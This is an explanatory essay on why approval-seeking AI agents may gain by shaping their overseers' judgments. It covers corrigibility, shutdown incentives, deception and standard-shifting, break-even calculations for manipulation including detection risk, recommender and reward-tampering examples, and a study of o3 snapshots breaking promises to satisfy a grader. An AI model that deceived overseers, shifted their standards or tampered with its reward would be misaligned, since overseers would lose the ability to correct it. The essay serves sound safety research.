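# Incentives for correction-seeking AI agents to shape their overseers' judgments

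## How human judgment enters an AI agent's objective

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. For many current agents, people supply part of that objective by rating the agent's answers, picking the better of two attempts, or stepping in to correct it. The person or group who makes these judgments is the agent's *overseer*. A *correction-seeking agent* has an objective or training that makes it pursue the overseer's approval, or invite the overseer's correction and act on it.

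An agent of this kind can score well by meeting its overseer's existing standards. It may also be able to score well by changing the overseer's judgments so that they are easier to satisfy, which is called *overseer-shaping* here. This matters because human judgment sets the agent's aim and is also the main check on whether that aim was right. If the overseer's standards have drifted towards whatever the agent produces, the overseer will see nothing to correct.

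### Reward, policy and reward model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets more reward in future. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which takes in a conversation and produces a reply.

For a board game, a programmer can write the reward down: one point for a win. For most useful tasks nobody knows how to do this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Their answer was to let a person judge the behaviour and to fit a second program, the *reward model*, that predicts those judgments. Three processes run side by side. The policy acts, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted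 reward. Pairs of short video clips of its behaviour go to a human overseer, who picks the better one. Meanwhile the reward model keeps adjusting to fit all the choices made so far. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the model gives to two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The reward model is used to save human time. Overseers in these experiments judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

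Meta has trained an assistant using ratings from its own users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people leave on the company's chatbot replies, about one for every thousand messages. They fitted a reward model to a million examples, each containing the recent conversation, the reply, and whether a heart followed. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave predicted hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that gave them none.

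It also scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and its tone became bubblier. When training pushed too hard on the heart score, replies kept ending in lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart as they close a conversation on a warm note. So the assistant's objective was a prediction of hearts, which were themselves a proxy for user satisfaction. The test gives no sign that anybody's standards changed, though, and the warmer tone may have pleased people whose tastes stayed the same.

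### Learning before acting and learning while acting

Han and colleagues trained a new assistant on the hearts people had left on earlier models' replies, and released it for testing only after training had finished. This is *offline learning*, in which data collection and learning finish before the system acts. The finished assistant may still change its user. She might get used to gushing replies and give more hearts next month. But those hearts do not enter the assistant's reward, because data collection ended before it first replied to her.

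In *online learning*, the agent keeps learning while it acts. When an assistant's reply changes the user, she rates later replies differently, and her new ratings update the reward model, which scores everything the assistant does from then on. If her ratings did not update the reward model, the assistant could not affect its reward by influencing them. Because they do, the human's feedback becomes a target for optimisation, as Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) put it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. *Feedback tampering* means influencing the feedback used to learn or update an agent's reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse it for the online setting in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form, but leave the details open.

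That reservation deserves some weight, since few commercial systems are trained offline once and never updated. A company that retrains its assistant every few months on fresh ratings runs a slow version of the same loop, because the effects of one release on its users end up in the training data for the next. In the April 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reports that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals in shaping ChatGPT, and that one update relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

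Some developers now retrain their models on user feedback every few hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that each cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours. Cursor says it releases a new version of its Composer assistant about every five hours. Such frequent updates are still the exception. *Position* describes the usual practice as "train-then-fix", where developers freeze an agent on release and retrain it once its performance drops, and argues that agents which still receive a reward signal should keep learning. One reason it gives is that a recommendation system changes its users' preferences by what it recommends, so a frozen policy becomes outdated. The same influence is a hazard for overseers, because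 an agent could shape the judgments it learns from. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a fixed set of user conversations in its experiments, but it also supports continual learning and predicts major gains from a deployed model that keeps updating on its own.

Christiano and colleagues tested offline feedback, gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. In place of a human overseer, they used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward in the task. The reward model captured only part of that true reward, and the agent sometimes pursued that part to extremes. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so it played endless identical rallies. Fresh feedback during training lets the overseer catch such failures. But because the overseer's later judgments then affect training, the agent has something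 to gain by changing them.

How much an agent can gain from shaping its overseer's judgments depends on how far into the future its objective extends, not only on whether it learns online. Cursor's autocomplete model earns credit for whether the programmer accepts the current suggestion, but not for what the programmer accepts next week. An approval-directed agent also has a short-term objective, since it picks whatever its overseer would approve of if they considered it now.

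### Corrigibility

Besides ratings, human judgment can enter through direct correction, in which the overseer sees the agent going wrong and stops it, retrains it or rewrites its goals. *Corrigibility* is the disposition to accept and assist such correction, and it includes not manipulating the overseer.

MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the idea as a new problem area. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition that researchers still start from; Nayebi (2026) restates their requirements as the basis of his own work. A corrigible agent, on their account,

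1. tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents that it builds.

Corrigibility has included non-manipulation from the start, because an agent can gain from misleading its programmers. If it maximises one goal and finds out that they meant another, it would do badly by its present goal if they changed it, so it gains if they go on believing that nothing is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* argues that the default plan for making AI systems safe, which is to find their failures and train them away one after another, collapses if the system hides them. Some writers are more hopeful and hold that an agent close enough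 to corrigible will help to make itself more so, which is known as the corrigibility basin argument.

Soares and colleagues studied the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button. To illustrate their result with invented numbers, suppose an agent scores 10 if it finishes its task and 4 if someone presses the button and it shuts down. Left alone, the programmers will press the button half of the time, so the agent expects to score 7. If it puts effort into dissuading them, its score for finishing drops to 9, but the chance of a press falls to one in ten. It then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it has an incentive to dissuade them. If shutting down scored 20, the agent would gain by provoking a press, perhaps through deliberately alarming behaviour. If both outcomes scored 10, it would have no reason to influence the programmers either way. Making the scores equal solves this simple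 case, but none of the proposals in the paper met all of its requirements.

As Soares and colleagues point out, "talking them round" in this example might be honest. An agent might reassure its programmers by taking extra care to make its sub-agents corrigible. Like lying, this takes effort and makes a button press less likely, so the arithmetic does not distinguish the honest agent from a liar.

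### Four ways to change a verdict

In the earlier example, the user has asked the assistant whether to replace her gas boiler with a heat pump. The assistant recommends the heat pump, and she is about to mark the answer down because she expects figures with sources and sees none.

The assistant can give her true and relevant information by pointing out that the sources are in a table she has not opened. She opens the table, finds the sources and approves. Her standard has not changed, but she now knows more about the case.

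The assistant can deceive its overseer about the case at hand. For example, it might claim to have checked its figures with three local installers when it has checked nothing, and she approves. This is a *deceived judgment*, in which she is wrong about the case but her standard stays the same. She would withdraw her approval if she saw a record of what the assistant had done. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Similarly, the assistant could say truthfully that its figures come from a government table but leave out that the table is ten years old.

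An AI agent can shift the standard its overseer uses to judge it. Suppose that over months of conversation, an assistant praises its overseer's quick decisions and treats her requests for sources as fussiness. She becomes content with unsourced advice and would approve of it even if she knew every fact about it. This *shifted standard* is harder to catch than deception because the usual remedy for a mistaken overseer is to show her what happened, and here she can look at the full record and approve again.

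The assistant can also influence the verdict by choosing what to ask, when to ask it, and whom to ask. It can ask "Was this clear?" when the doubt is about whether the answer was right. It can ask for a rating before the installer's quote arrives, or ask the user's husband, who likes everything. None of this gives anyone a false belief or changes anyone's standards. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends, and who knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. If banking is the easier way to do well, the child can settle the matter by asking the mother.

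Real cases mix changes in beliefs with changes in standards. Good information about heat pumps may also teach the user what a good source looks like, which changes her standard as well as her beliefs. Not every change in standards is a loss. If she learns from the assistant to demand better evidence, the assistant's job becomes harder, so this is not overseer-shaping. Carroll and colleagues add that some systems are meant to change people, such as software that picks exercises for a maths student, which would be useless if it didn't change the student's beliefs.

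### Incentive, intention and side effect

Suppose that the user's standards did fall after a year with the assistant. There are several things this might mean.

A change in users might be a *side effect*, meaning that the assistant gains nothing from it. For example, users of a chatty assistant may start to write chattier emails, which doesn't affect any ratings. A side effect can even lower the assistant's later ratings, as when careful answers make a user more demanding.

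An *influence incentive* exists when the agent would gain, under its objective, from causing a change in the overseer. Everitt and colleagues give a two-part test for what they call an instrumental goal: the agent can cause the event, and the event increases the agent's reward. Despite the name, an event can meet this test without the agent pursuing it. Carroll and colleagues list reasons why a system may never act on an incentive, including too little data, training or capacity. Conversely, a randomly initialised system could, with tiny probability, behave in a thoroughly manipulative way without any training having rewarded it.

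*Intention* requires more. Under the definition that Carroll and colleagues adopt, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal version, which separates the effects an agent acts to bring about from accidental ones and makes this distinction depend on the agent's beliefs. A practical test follows from these definitions. The tester changes the situation so that lower standards no longer bring better ratings, lets the assistant find this out, and checks whether it stops lowering the standards.

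An incentive can lead an assistant to lower its users' standards without intending to, and this may turn out to be common. Some of the assistant's replies happen to belittle sources, the users who read them become easier to please, and a training algorithm that credits the replies with the later ratings makes such replies more frequent. The assistant then lowers standards reliably, even if nothing in it resembles a plan. The absence of a plan is therefore weak reassurance to an overseer. A change in users is also only weak evidence of an incentive.

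The distinction also reveals an ambiguity in the term "corrigibility". The second requirement in Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper concerns only conduct, in that the agent must not attempt to manipulate its programmers. MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* uses the word only for agents that have no incentive to manipulate. Soares and colleagues hoped for this stronger property too. They considered adding a penalty for deception to the agent's objective but rejected the idea because the incentive would remain, and the agent would gain by finding ways to influence its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

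## Why an approval-seeking agent may gain by changing what people approve of

The case for expecting an incentive to shape overseers rests on five premises.

1. Developers train or select the agent for the approval it collects over a stretch of time.
2. What the agent does now can change what its overseer approves of later.
3. The agent can meet some standards more cheaply than others.
4. Moving the overseer to a cheaper standard costs the agent less than the cheaper standard then saves it.
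5. Nothing in the agent's objective counts against moving the overseer.

If all five conditions hold, the agent gains by shaping its overseer's judgments, and other things being equal it gains most by moving the overseer towards approving of whatever it can most easily supply. For example, the assistant that advises on heat pumps needs many searches to find good figures and sometimes gets them wrong, but it can sound confident without effort. It therefore gains if the user comes to care less about sources and more about a confident tone. An assistant that was quick to find sources but bad at charming users would gain from a user who cared more about sources and less about charm.

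The conclusion is only that an approval-seeking agent would gain by shaping its overseers' judgments. The best-known objection is to the further claim that a trained agent would act on this incentive.

### When the attempt breaks even

Given the relevant numbers, one can calculate whether the fourth premise holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent earns 0.6 approval per period under a demanding standard and 0.9 under an easy one. It can spend one period trying to shift the overseer to the easy standard, but its work suffers during that period, so it earns only 0.3. The attempt succeeds with probability p, in which case the easy standard lasts. Otherwise, the overseer keeps the demanding standard and does not penalize the agent for trying.

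Over T periods, an agent that never tries earns 0.6T. An agent that tries at the start earns 0.3 in the first period and expects 0.6 + 0.3p in each of the T − 1 periods that follow. The attempt therefore changes its expected total by

0.3p(T − 1) − 0.3,

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(T − 1).

With ten periods to go, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 0.11. With a hundred periods, the chance need only be just above 0.01, and with three it must be better than even. With two periods, even certain success only makes up for what the agent loses by trying. With one, the attempt is never worthwhile, because there is no later period in which to benefit from the easy standard. An agent with a long future can therefore gain from attempts that are too unlikely to succeed to be worthwhile for an otherwise identical agent with a short one.

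Many training algorithms have no fixed last period and instead multiply reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each period of delay. The agent then gains from the attempt when p is greater than (1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is about 0.11 when γ is 0.9, and the agent never gains when γ is 0.5 or less.

The result depends on how much easier the easy standard is. Suppose it brings 0.7 instead of 0.9, with everything else as before. The agent still gives up 0.3 to make the attempt, but success now gains it only 0.1 per period. It therefore needs p above 3/(T − 1), which is about 0.33 for ten periods. For four or fewer periods, no p is high enough. In general, if the agent gives up c to make the attempt and gains s per period from success, p must exceed c/(s(T − 1)).

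The same calculation qualifies the claim that an agent gains most by shifting an overseer's standards towards whatever is easiest to supply. An overseer who approved of everything would be worth 1.0 per period to the agent but may be very hard to produce. Over ten periods, the agent does better with a 0.3 chance of reaching the 0.9 standard, which has a net value of 0.51, than with a 0.1 chance of reaching the 1.0 standard, which has a net value of only 0.06.

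### An assistant, a news feed and a simulated recommender

A personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings may gain by changing what she wants. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a platform for testing whether agents interfere with their own feedback. The assistant could make its user dependent on addictive games, which would make her preferences easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy. An assistant that has to guess what she would like to do this evening will sometimes guess wrong, but it can reliably satisfy her if she always wants the next level of the same game. Its ratings would rise overall even though it had become no better at assisting.

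Kumar and colleagues add some milder examples. The assistant might persuade its user that the services it can easily automate are the ones that matter most to her. It might also persuade her to distrust sources that are likely to criticize it. These examples are illustrations, and the paper gives no data about real assistants.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a similar account of social media feeds in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they already like to click on, but it can also change them so that their clicks become more predictable. Russell holds that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm gains by making its users more extreme. He writes as if this were already happening and attributes a good deal of recent political history to it.

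It is better to treat this as a hypothesis. Besides the five premises, it requires that extreme users actually be more predictable and that the algorithm influence them enough for training to detect the effect despite the noise. Research on social media has not established this. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for the first three popular ideas mixed and complain that almost every paper defines the terms differently.

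Even clear evidence of growing extremism would not show what caused it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, many of the ills that people blame on either algorithms or human behaviour come from both together. American politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A feed optimized only for the next click could have had this effect without any incentive to change anyone's tastes.

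A simulation can at least show whether a learning algorithm would find Russell's strategy if that strategy were available. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a recommender that offers a simulated user 30 political articles in a row. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns reward from clicks. Their "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on any other. They also added a rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that showing a partisan user articles from the opposing side raises her chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 0.75.

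The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of each run identifying what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. After that, it could get more clicks from them with left-wing articles than at the start.

This is the break-even example with losses in several periods instead of one. For the strong-left user, each right-wing article brings the recommender 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, so showing seven or eight of them loses a little over two clicks. If she ends up at the ceiling, each of the fifteen or so remaining articles brings an extra 0.35 clicks, or about five in total.

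The recommender exploited every simulated user in this way except the centrist, probably because the rule depends on the user having an opposing side, and a centrist has none.

Since Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, their result is no evidence that real readers respond this way. It does show that a standard algorithm can learn to give up early reward to change a user's opinions, without being told to. They chose simple Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action, because it provably converges on the best policy. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and is better suited to industrial scale, has no such guarantee and might have settled on a harmless policy.

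### Where the premises hold and where they fail

Developers choose whether an agent's objective covers a stretch of time. The objective of Meta's assistant, for instance, did not count later hearts. But developers face commercial pressure to use longer objectives. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have gained significantly more engagement than systems that learn only from the immediate result of each recommendation, and that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to adopt them.

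How easily an agent can affect later approval depends partly on its job. A warehouse robot can move boxes without affecting its supervisor's opinions. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent is less likely to avoid tampering by chance when its task requires talking to the supervisor, because its work then involves the person who gives it feedback. An assistant that gives advice is always in this position, since it can't do its job without affecting what the user thinks.

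People also resist. They notice flattery, ask a friend or switch to another product. The break-even example understates the effect of this resistance, because a failed attempt does the agent no harm after the first period. Suppose that with probability q the overseer notices the attempt and gives the agent only 0.3 in every later period. The agent now gains only when p − q is greater than 1/(T − 1). Over ten periods, a 0.3 chance of success against a 0.2 chance of being caught falls just short, because 0.1 is less than 1/9. The risk of being caught is a serious deterrent for an agent that deals with alert people over a long time.

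It deters some kinds of shaping more than others, because a sudden change of tone is easier to spot than a standard that slips a little each week.

Users' resistance can even help the agent if it leads them to leave. Krueger and colleagues, as summarised by Kasirzadeh and Evans, observed that a recommender can gain by attracting users who are easier to serve, as well as by changing the users it has. If the demanding users leave in disgust, the average rating from those who stay goes up, and a developer who looks only at that average will see an improvement.

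Some standards are easier for an agent to meet than others, since every agent is better at some things than at others. Kumar and colleagues give one reason why the easier standards may often be the less desirable ones. Short-term goals are easier for machine learning systems than long-term goals, because there is more data about them and because they have easily measured proxies, such as engagement.

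The gap could close as agents improve. An agent that already earns 0.89 under the demanding standard has almost nothing to gain from the easy one. But Kumar and colleagues note that a more capable agent also finds it easier to tamper with its feedback and to recognise when doing so would benefit it. The net effect on the incentive to shape people's judgments will depend on whether the agent's skill at the work grows faster than its skill at influence, and on whether people give it harder work as it improves.

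The agent may also gain more approval by serving honestly than by trying to shift the standard. Suppose that it could spend its one period at 0.3 learning to find better sources, and that this would certainly raise its approval under the demanding standard from 0.6 to 0.8. It would then gain 0.2 in every later period, compared with an expected 0.3p from trying to shift the standard. Learning is the better choice unless p is above two thirds. It also reduces the incentive to shift the standard afterward. Once the agent's approval is 0.8, a shift would add only 0.1 per period, and the attempt would lower its approval by 0.5 for one period. With ten periods to go, the attempt would increase its total expected approval only if p were above 0.56.

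This objection is strong when the overseer can tell good work from bad. If she can't, better work earns no more approval, and the agent doesn't get the 0.8. For example, a user who can't check figures for a heat pump will rate careful research and confident guesswork the same. Honest service also loses its advantage once the agent can't do any better work.

A plain approval objective satisfies the last premise by default, because it rewards approval regardless of how that approval came about. The overseer provides a partial safeguard if she lowers the agent's ratings when she notices and dislikes its attempts to influence her. This does not protect against influence that she fails to recognise or has come to welcome.

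### Would a trained agent act on the incentive?

The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect training to produce an agent whose main aim is reward, even if the premises all hold for some assistant. On his account, reward is a signal that changes the agent, and nothing in training makes the agent want that signal.

Turner's example is an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens whatever in the agent led it to bin the rubbish, such as spotting litter and grabbing it. Thoughts about the button play no part in this, so the presses do not strengthen them. When the agent later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. Turner asks why we should expect an agent trained in a blue room to pursue reward any more than blue walls.

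Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that care mainly about reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about it. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever reliably goes with reward. An assistant that earned its overseers' approval with well-sourced answers might therefore simply become an assistant that gives well-sourced answers. In that case, it would not try to lower its user's standards even if it had the opportunity.

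In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay's claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without planning from a model of the world. He also accepts that some algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but says the proofs don't apply to real agents, which can't try everything. Such a proof does apply to the simulated recommender, so its behaviour does little to refute him. But the essayist gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and the exchange prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*.

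Paul Christiano made the main counter-argument in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well enough, it will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour the first policy over time. Lukas Finnveden applied this to human feedback, where ratings often don't quite match how well the task was done. An AI trained on ratings can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out which action will be rated highest. Steve Byrnes replied that a small advantage doesn't necessarily determine which policy training produces, since other features of training may favour one that gets slightly less reward.

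Recent evidence gives Christiano's side some support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fed made-up documents to two copies of each snapshot, so that one copy came to believe that its automated grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. Later in training, the model's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. An early snapshot broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second, while a late snapshot did so 87% and 9% of the time.

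This is hard to reconcile with the view that training leaves a model indifferent to its judge. It doesn't quite contradict Turner, who defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward, because the o3 snapshots broke their promises in order to complete the task. Overseer-shaping also requires changing the overseer's preferences, whereas the snapshots followed the grader's supposed preferences and had no opportunity to change them.

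A better reply is that the argument from the five premises doesn't need an agent that wants approval. Turner himself holds that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A habit of belittling sources would be one such groove, and training can strengthen it without any plan on the agent's part.

Three conditions have to hold for this to happen. The agent must happen to try the behavior during training, the algorithm must credit earlier replies for later approval, and the effect must be distinguishable from chance. Even a very small effect can be detected with enough data. Suppose that a reply which belittles sources raises the user's chance of approving next time from 0.60 to 0.61. A hundred conversations would be too few to distinguish this from luck. A gap of that size reaches twice its standard error, the usual rough test, only after around 20,000 conversations of each kind. A small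 laboratory study would struggle to collect that many, but a popular assistant would have them quickly.

Developers can produce the same effect without any such credit in the training algorithm. A company might test two versions of its assistant for three months and keep the one with the higher ratings at the end. If one version has made its users less demanding, it has an advantage, and the company may well keep it. This can happen even if neither assistant has a concept of reward, so doubts about what trained agents want don't apply.

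Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits its influence on users' preferences if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on those preferences. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so an assistant could be exploiting its influence through habit alone.

An agent that influences people out of habit is still more limited than one that plans to. Training can reinforce only the kinds of influence that the agent happened to try and that people responded to. Where people's standards are hard to change, training will mostly reinforce doing the work. An agent that deliberately pursued approval could work out how to change a new overseer's standards using a method that never came up in training.

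## Reading influence incentives from causal diagrams

The break-even calculation needs numbers that developers rarely have, such as the chance that an attempt to shift an overseer's standards will succeed. A *causal influence diagram* needs much less information. It shows what an agent decides, what its decisions can affect, and what its objective depends on. Sometimes that is enough to rule out an influence incentive.

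Decision analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) applied them to AI agents to work out what an agent might have an incentive to observe or control.

### Nodes, arrows and information links

A diagram has three kinds of node. A square *decision node* stands for a choice the agent makes. A round *chance node* stands for anything else that can vary. A diamond-shaped *utility node* stands for a number the agent tries to maximise. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum.

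In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who must decide whether to water his lawn. The sprinkler is his decision node and the greenness of the grass is his utility node. The weather, the weather forecast and the arrival of the newspaper are chance nodes.

Solid arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The sprinkler and the weather both affect the grass, so each has an arrow to it, and the weather has another arrow to the forecast. Dotted arrows are *information links*, which run into a decision and show what the agent knows when making it. Mr Jones has seen the forecast and knows whether the newspaper has come. He doesn't know what the weather will be, so there is no dotted arrow from the weather to the sprinkler.

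The arrows in a causal diagram cannot form a loop. Because an assistant and its user influence each other, the diagram needs separate nodes for different times, such as one for the user's opinion today and another for her opinion next month.

The arrows show what may depend on what, but not how strongly. To complete the model, the modeller must specify the probability of each value of every chance and utility node, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The agent's policy specifies the probabilities for each decision node, given only the values of the nodes with information links into it.

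### The path criterion

Mr Jones might like to control the weather, since it affects his grass, but nothing he does with the sprinkler will change it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that the 2019 analysis ignored this limit. Under its definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign on the spot, even if it has no way of doing so. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the term *instrumental control incentive* for the narrower case, where the agent can affect a variable and the variable in turn makes a difference to its utility. Their criterion for a diagram with one decision is this:

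*A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node.*

A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and its last node counts as lying on it. In Mr Jones's diagram, only the grass qualifies.

A small example shows what the incentive amounts to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender fills a user's feed for a month with either balanced or partisan political posts. She starts out moderate. Balanced posts leave her moderate, while partisan posts soon make her partisan. Her chance of clicking on a post depends on the post and on her opinions by then:

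| | She is moderate | She is partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced post | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Partisan post | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The recommender does best with partisan posts, which earn 0.6 clicks each, compared with 0.5 for balanced ones. We can test for the incentive by imagining two copies of its decision, one that determines which posts the user sees and another that determines only what happens to her opinions. If the first copy stays at "partisan" and the second switches to "balanced", she sees partisan posts but stays moderate, and her chance of clicking falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Because the decision's effect on her opinions changes how often she clicks, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

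Let U be the agent's utility and X the variable in question. U(X_d) is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under some alternative decision d, while the agent's actual decision determines everything else. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U, given what the agent knows when it decides. The difference can be positive or negative. If partisan posts were still the best choice but the user's change of opinion reduced the recommender's clicks, the recommender would have an incentive to keep her opinion as it was.

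Everitt and colleagues mention a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which leads to the same condition on paths. The test is whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no effect on the variable. Here it would, because balanced posts would score higher, 0.5 to 0.4, if nothing could change the user's opinions.

The criterion is conclusive only when a path is missing. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the second copy of the decision can't change the variable. If no path leads from the variable to a utility node, changing the variable can't affect the utility. In either case, the incentive is impossible for any parameter values.

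A path shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by letting every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the agent's choice reaches its utility unchanged. Other numbers on the same diagram can produce no incentive. In the shutdown-button example, the arrows are the same whether shutting down scores 4 or 10, but at 10 the agent has no reason to influence its programmers.

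A path in a causal diagram from an assistant's replies, through its user's standards, to its later ratings is a reason to investigate further. The path can't show whether shifting those standards would benefit the assistant overall.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

The recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives* has five nodes: the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions, the posts the recommender shows, the user's influenced opinions, and her clicks. Her original opinions affect both the model and her influenced opinions. An information link runs from the model to the decision about posts. The posts affect her clicks and her influenced opinions, which also affect her clicks.

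Two paths therefore lead from the posts to the clicks. One is direct, since people click on posts that they like. The other runs through the influenced opinions, so the recommender may have an incentive to change those opinions. The original opinions also affect the clicks, but the posts can't change them.

Designers can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, because what people read affects what they think, but they can remove the arrow from opinions to utility. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still change her opinions, but her changed opinions no longer affect the utility. The recommender still has an incentive to earn predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts she would like. In the invented example, it scores each post as if she were still moderate, and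 balanced posts score highest.

This works only if the predictor estimates what the original user would click on. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks a post would get if users saw only that post. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post while collecting the data.

Training the predictor on ordinary click logs could undo the fix. Suppose the logs come from people who have already spent a month with one kind of feed. Most clicks on partisan posts then come from people whom such posts have made partisan, so the predictor learns to predict 0.6 for partisan posts and 0.5 for balanced ones. The recommender goes back to showing partisan posts, even though its diagram has no arrow from changed opinions to predicted clicks.

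Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this case to criticise the method. *Agent Incentives* states the condition on the predictor in its text, but the diagram is the same whether or not the condition holds. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its causes. When the predictor is trained on logs, an arrow runs from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, because if people reacted differently to posts, the logs and the predictor would differ. The recommender's policy would then differ too. Kenton and colleagues count this as goal-directed influence, since the system adapts to the way its posts change people. They conclude that the path criterion is trustworthy only when the mechanisms of all non-decision variables are independent of one another.

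The objection is serious for systems that learn from human feedback, since the data nearly always come from people who have used some earlier version. It also gives developers something to check, namely whether the predictor would have been different if earlier feeds had changed people's opinions in another way.

Even with a good predictor, using a user's original opinions is difficult in practice, because her tastes change for many reasons and a feed based on her opinions from five years ago will annoy her. If the developer measures her "original" opinions again each month, each measurement includes any effect the feed had on her the month before. The incentive to influence her then returns if training credits this month's posts with next month's predicted clicks.

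### Rocks, diamonds and a user who corrects the agent

The recommender has a fixed way of turning clicks into reward. An agent that accepts correction may have a reward function that changes while it acts. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues studies this case using a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. At each step, its reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

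The two θs are the *reward parameters*. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the *intended* parameters are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The *implemented* parameters, which determine the reward the agent receives, start out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user sets the implemented parameters to the intended values. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on either of two other squares, each of which switches one parameter between −1 and 1.

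A standard agent that finds the best policy sets both parameters to 1 and then collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive a reward of 3 at every step, while the intended reward function would give it −1.

In the diagram, each step has nodes for the state of the grid, the agent's action, the implemented parameters and the reward. The intended parameters have a separate node. The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path from its action through the next state to the reward. Another path runs from its action through the next implemented parameters to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with those parameters.

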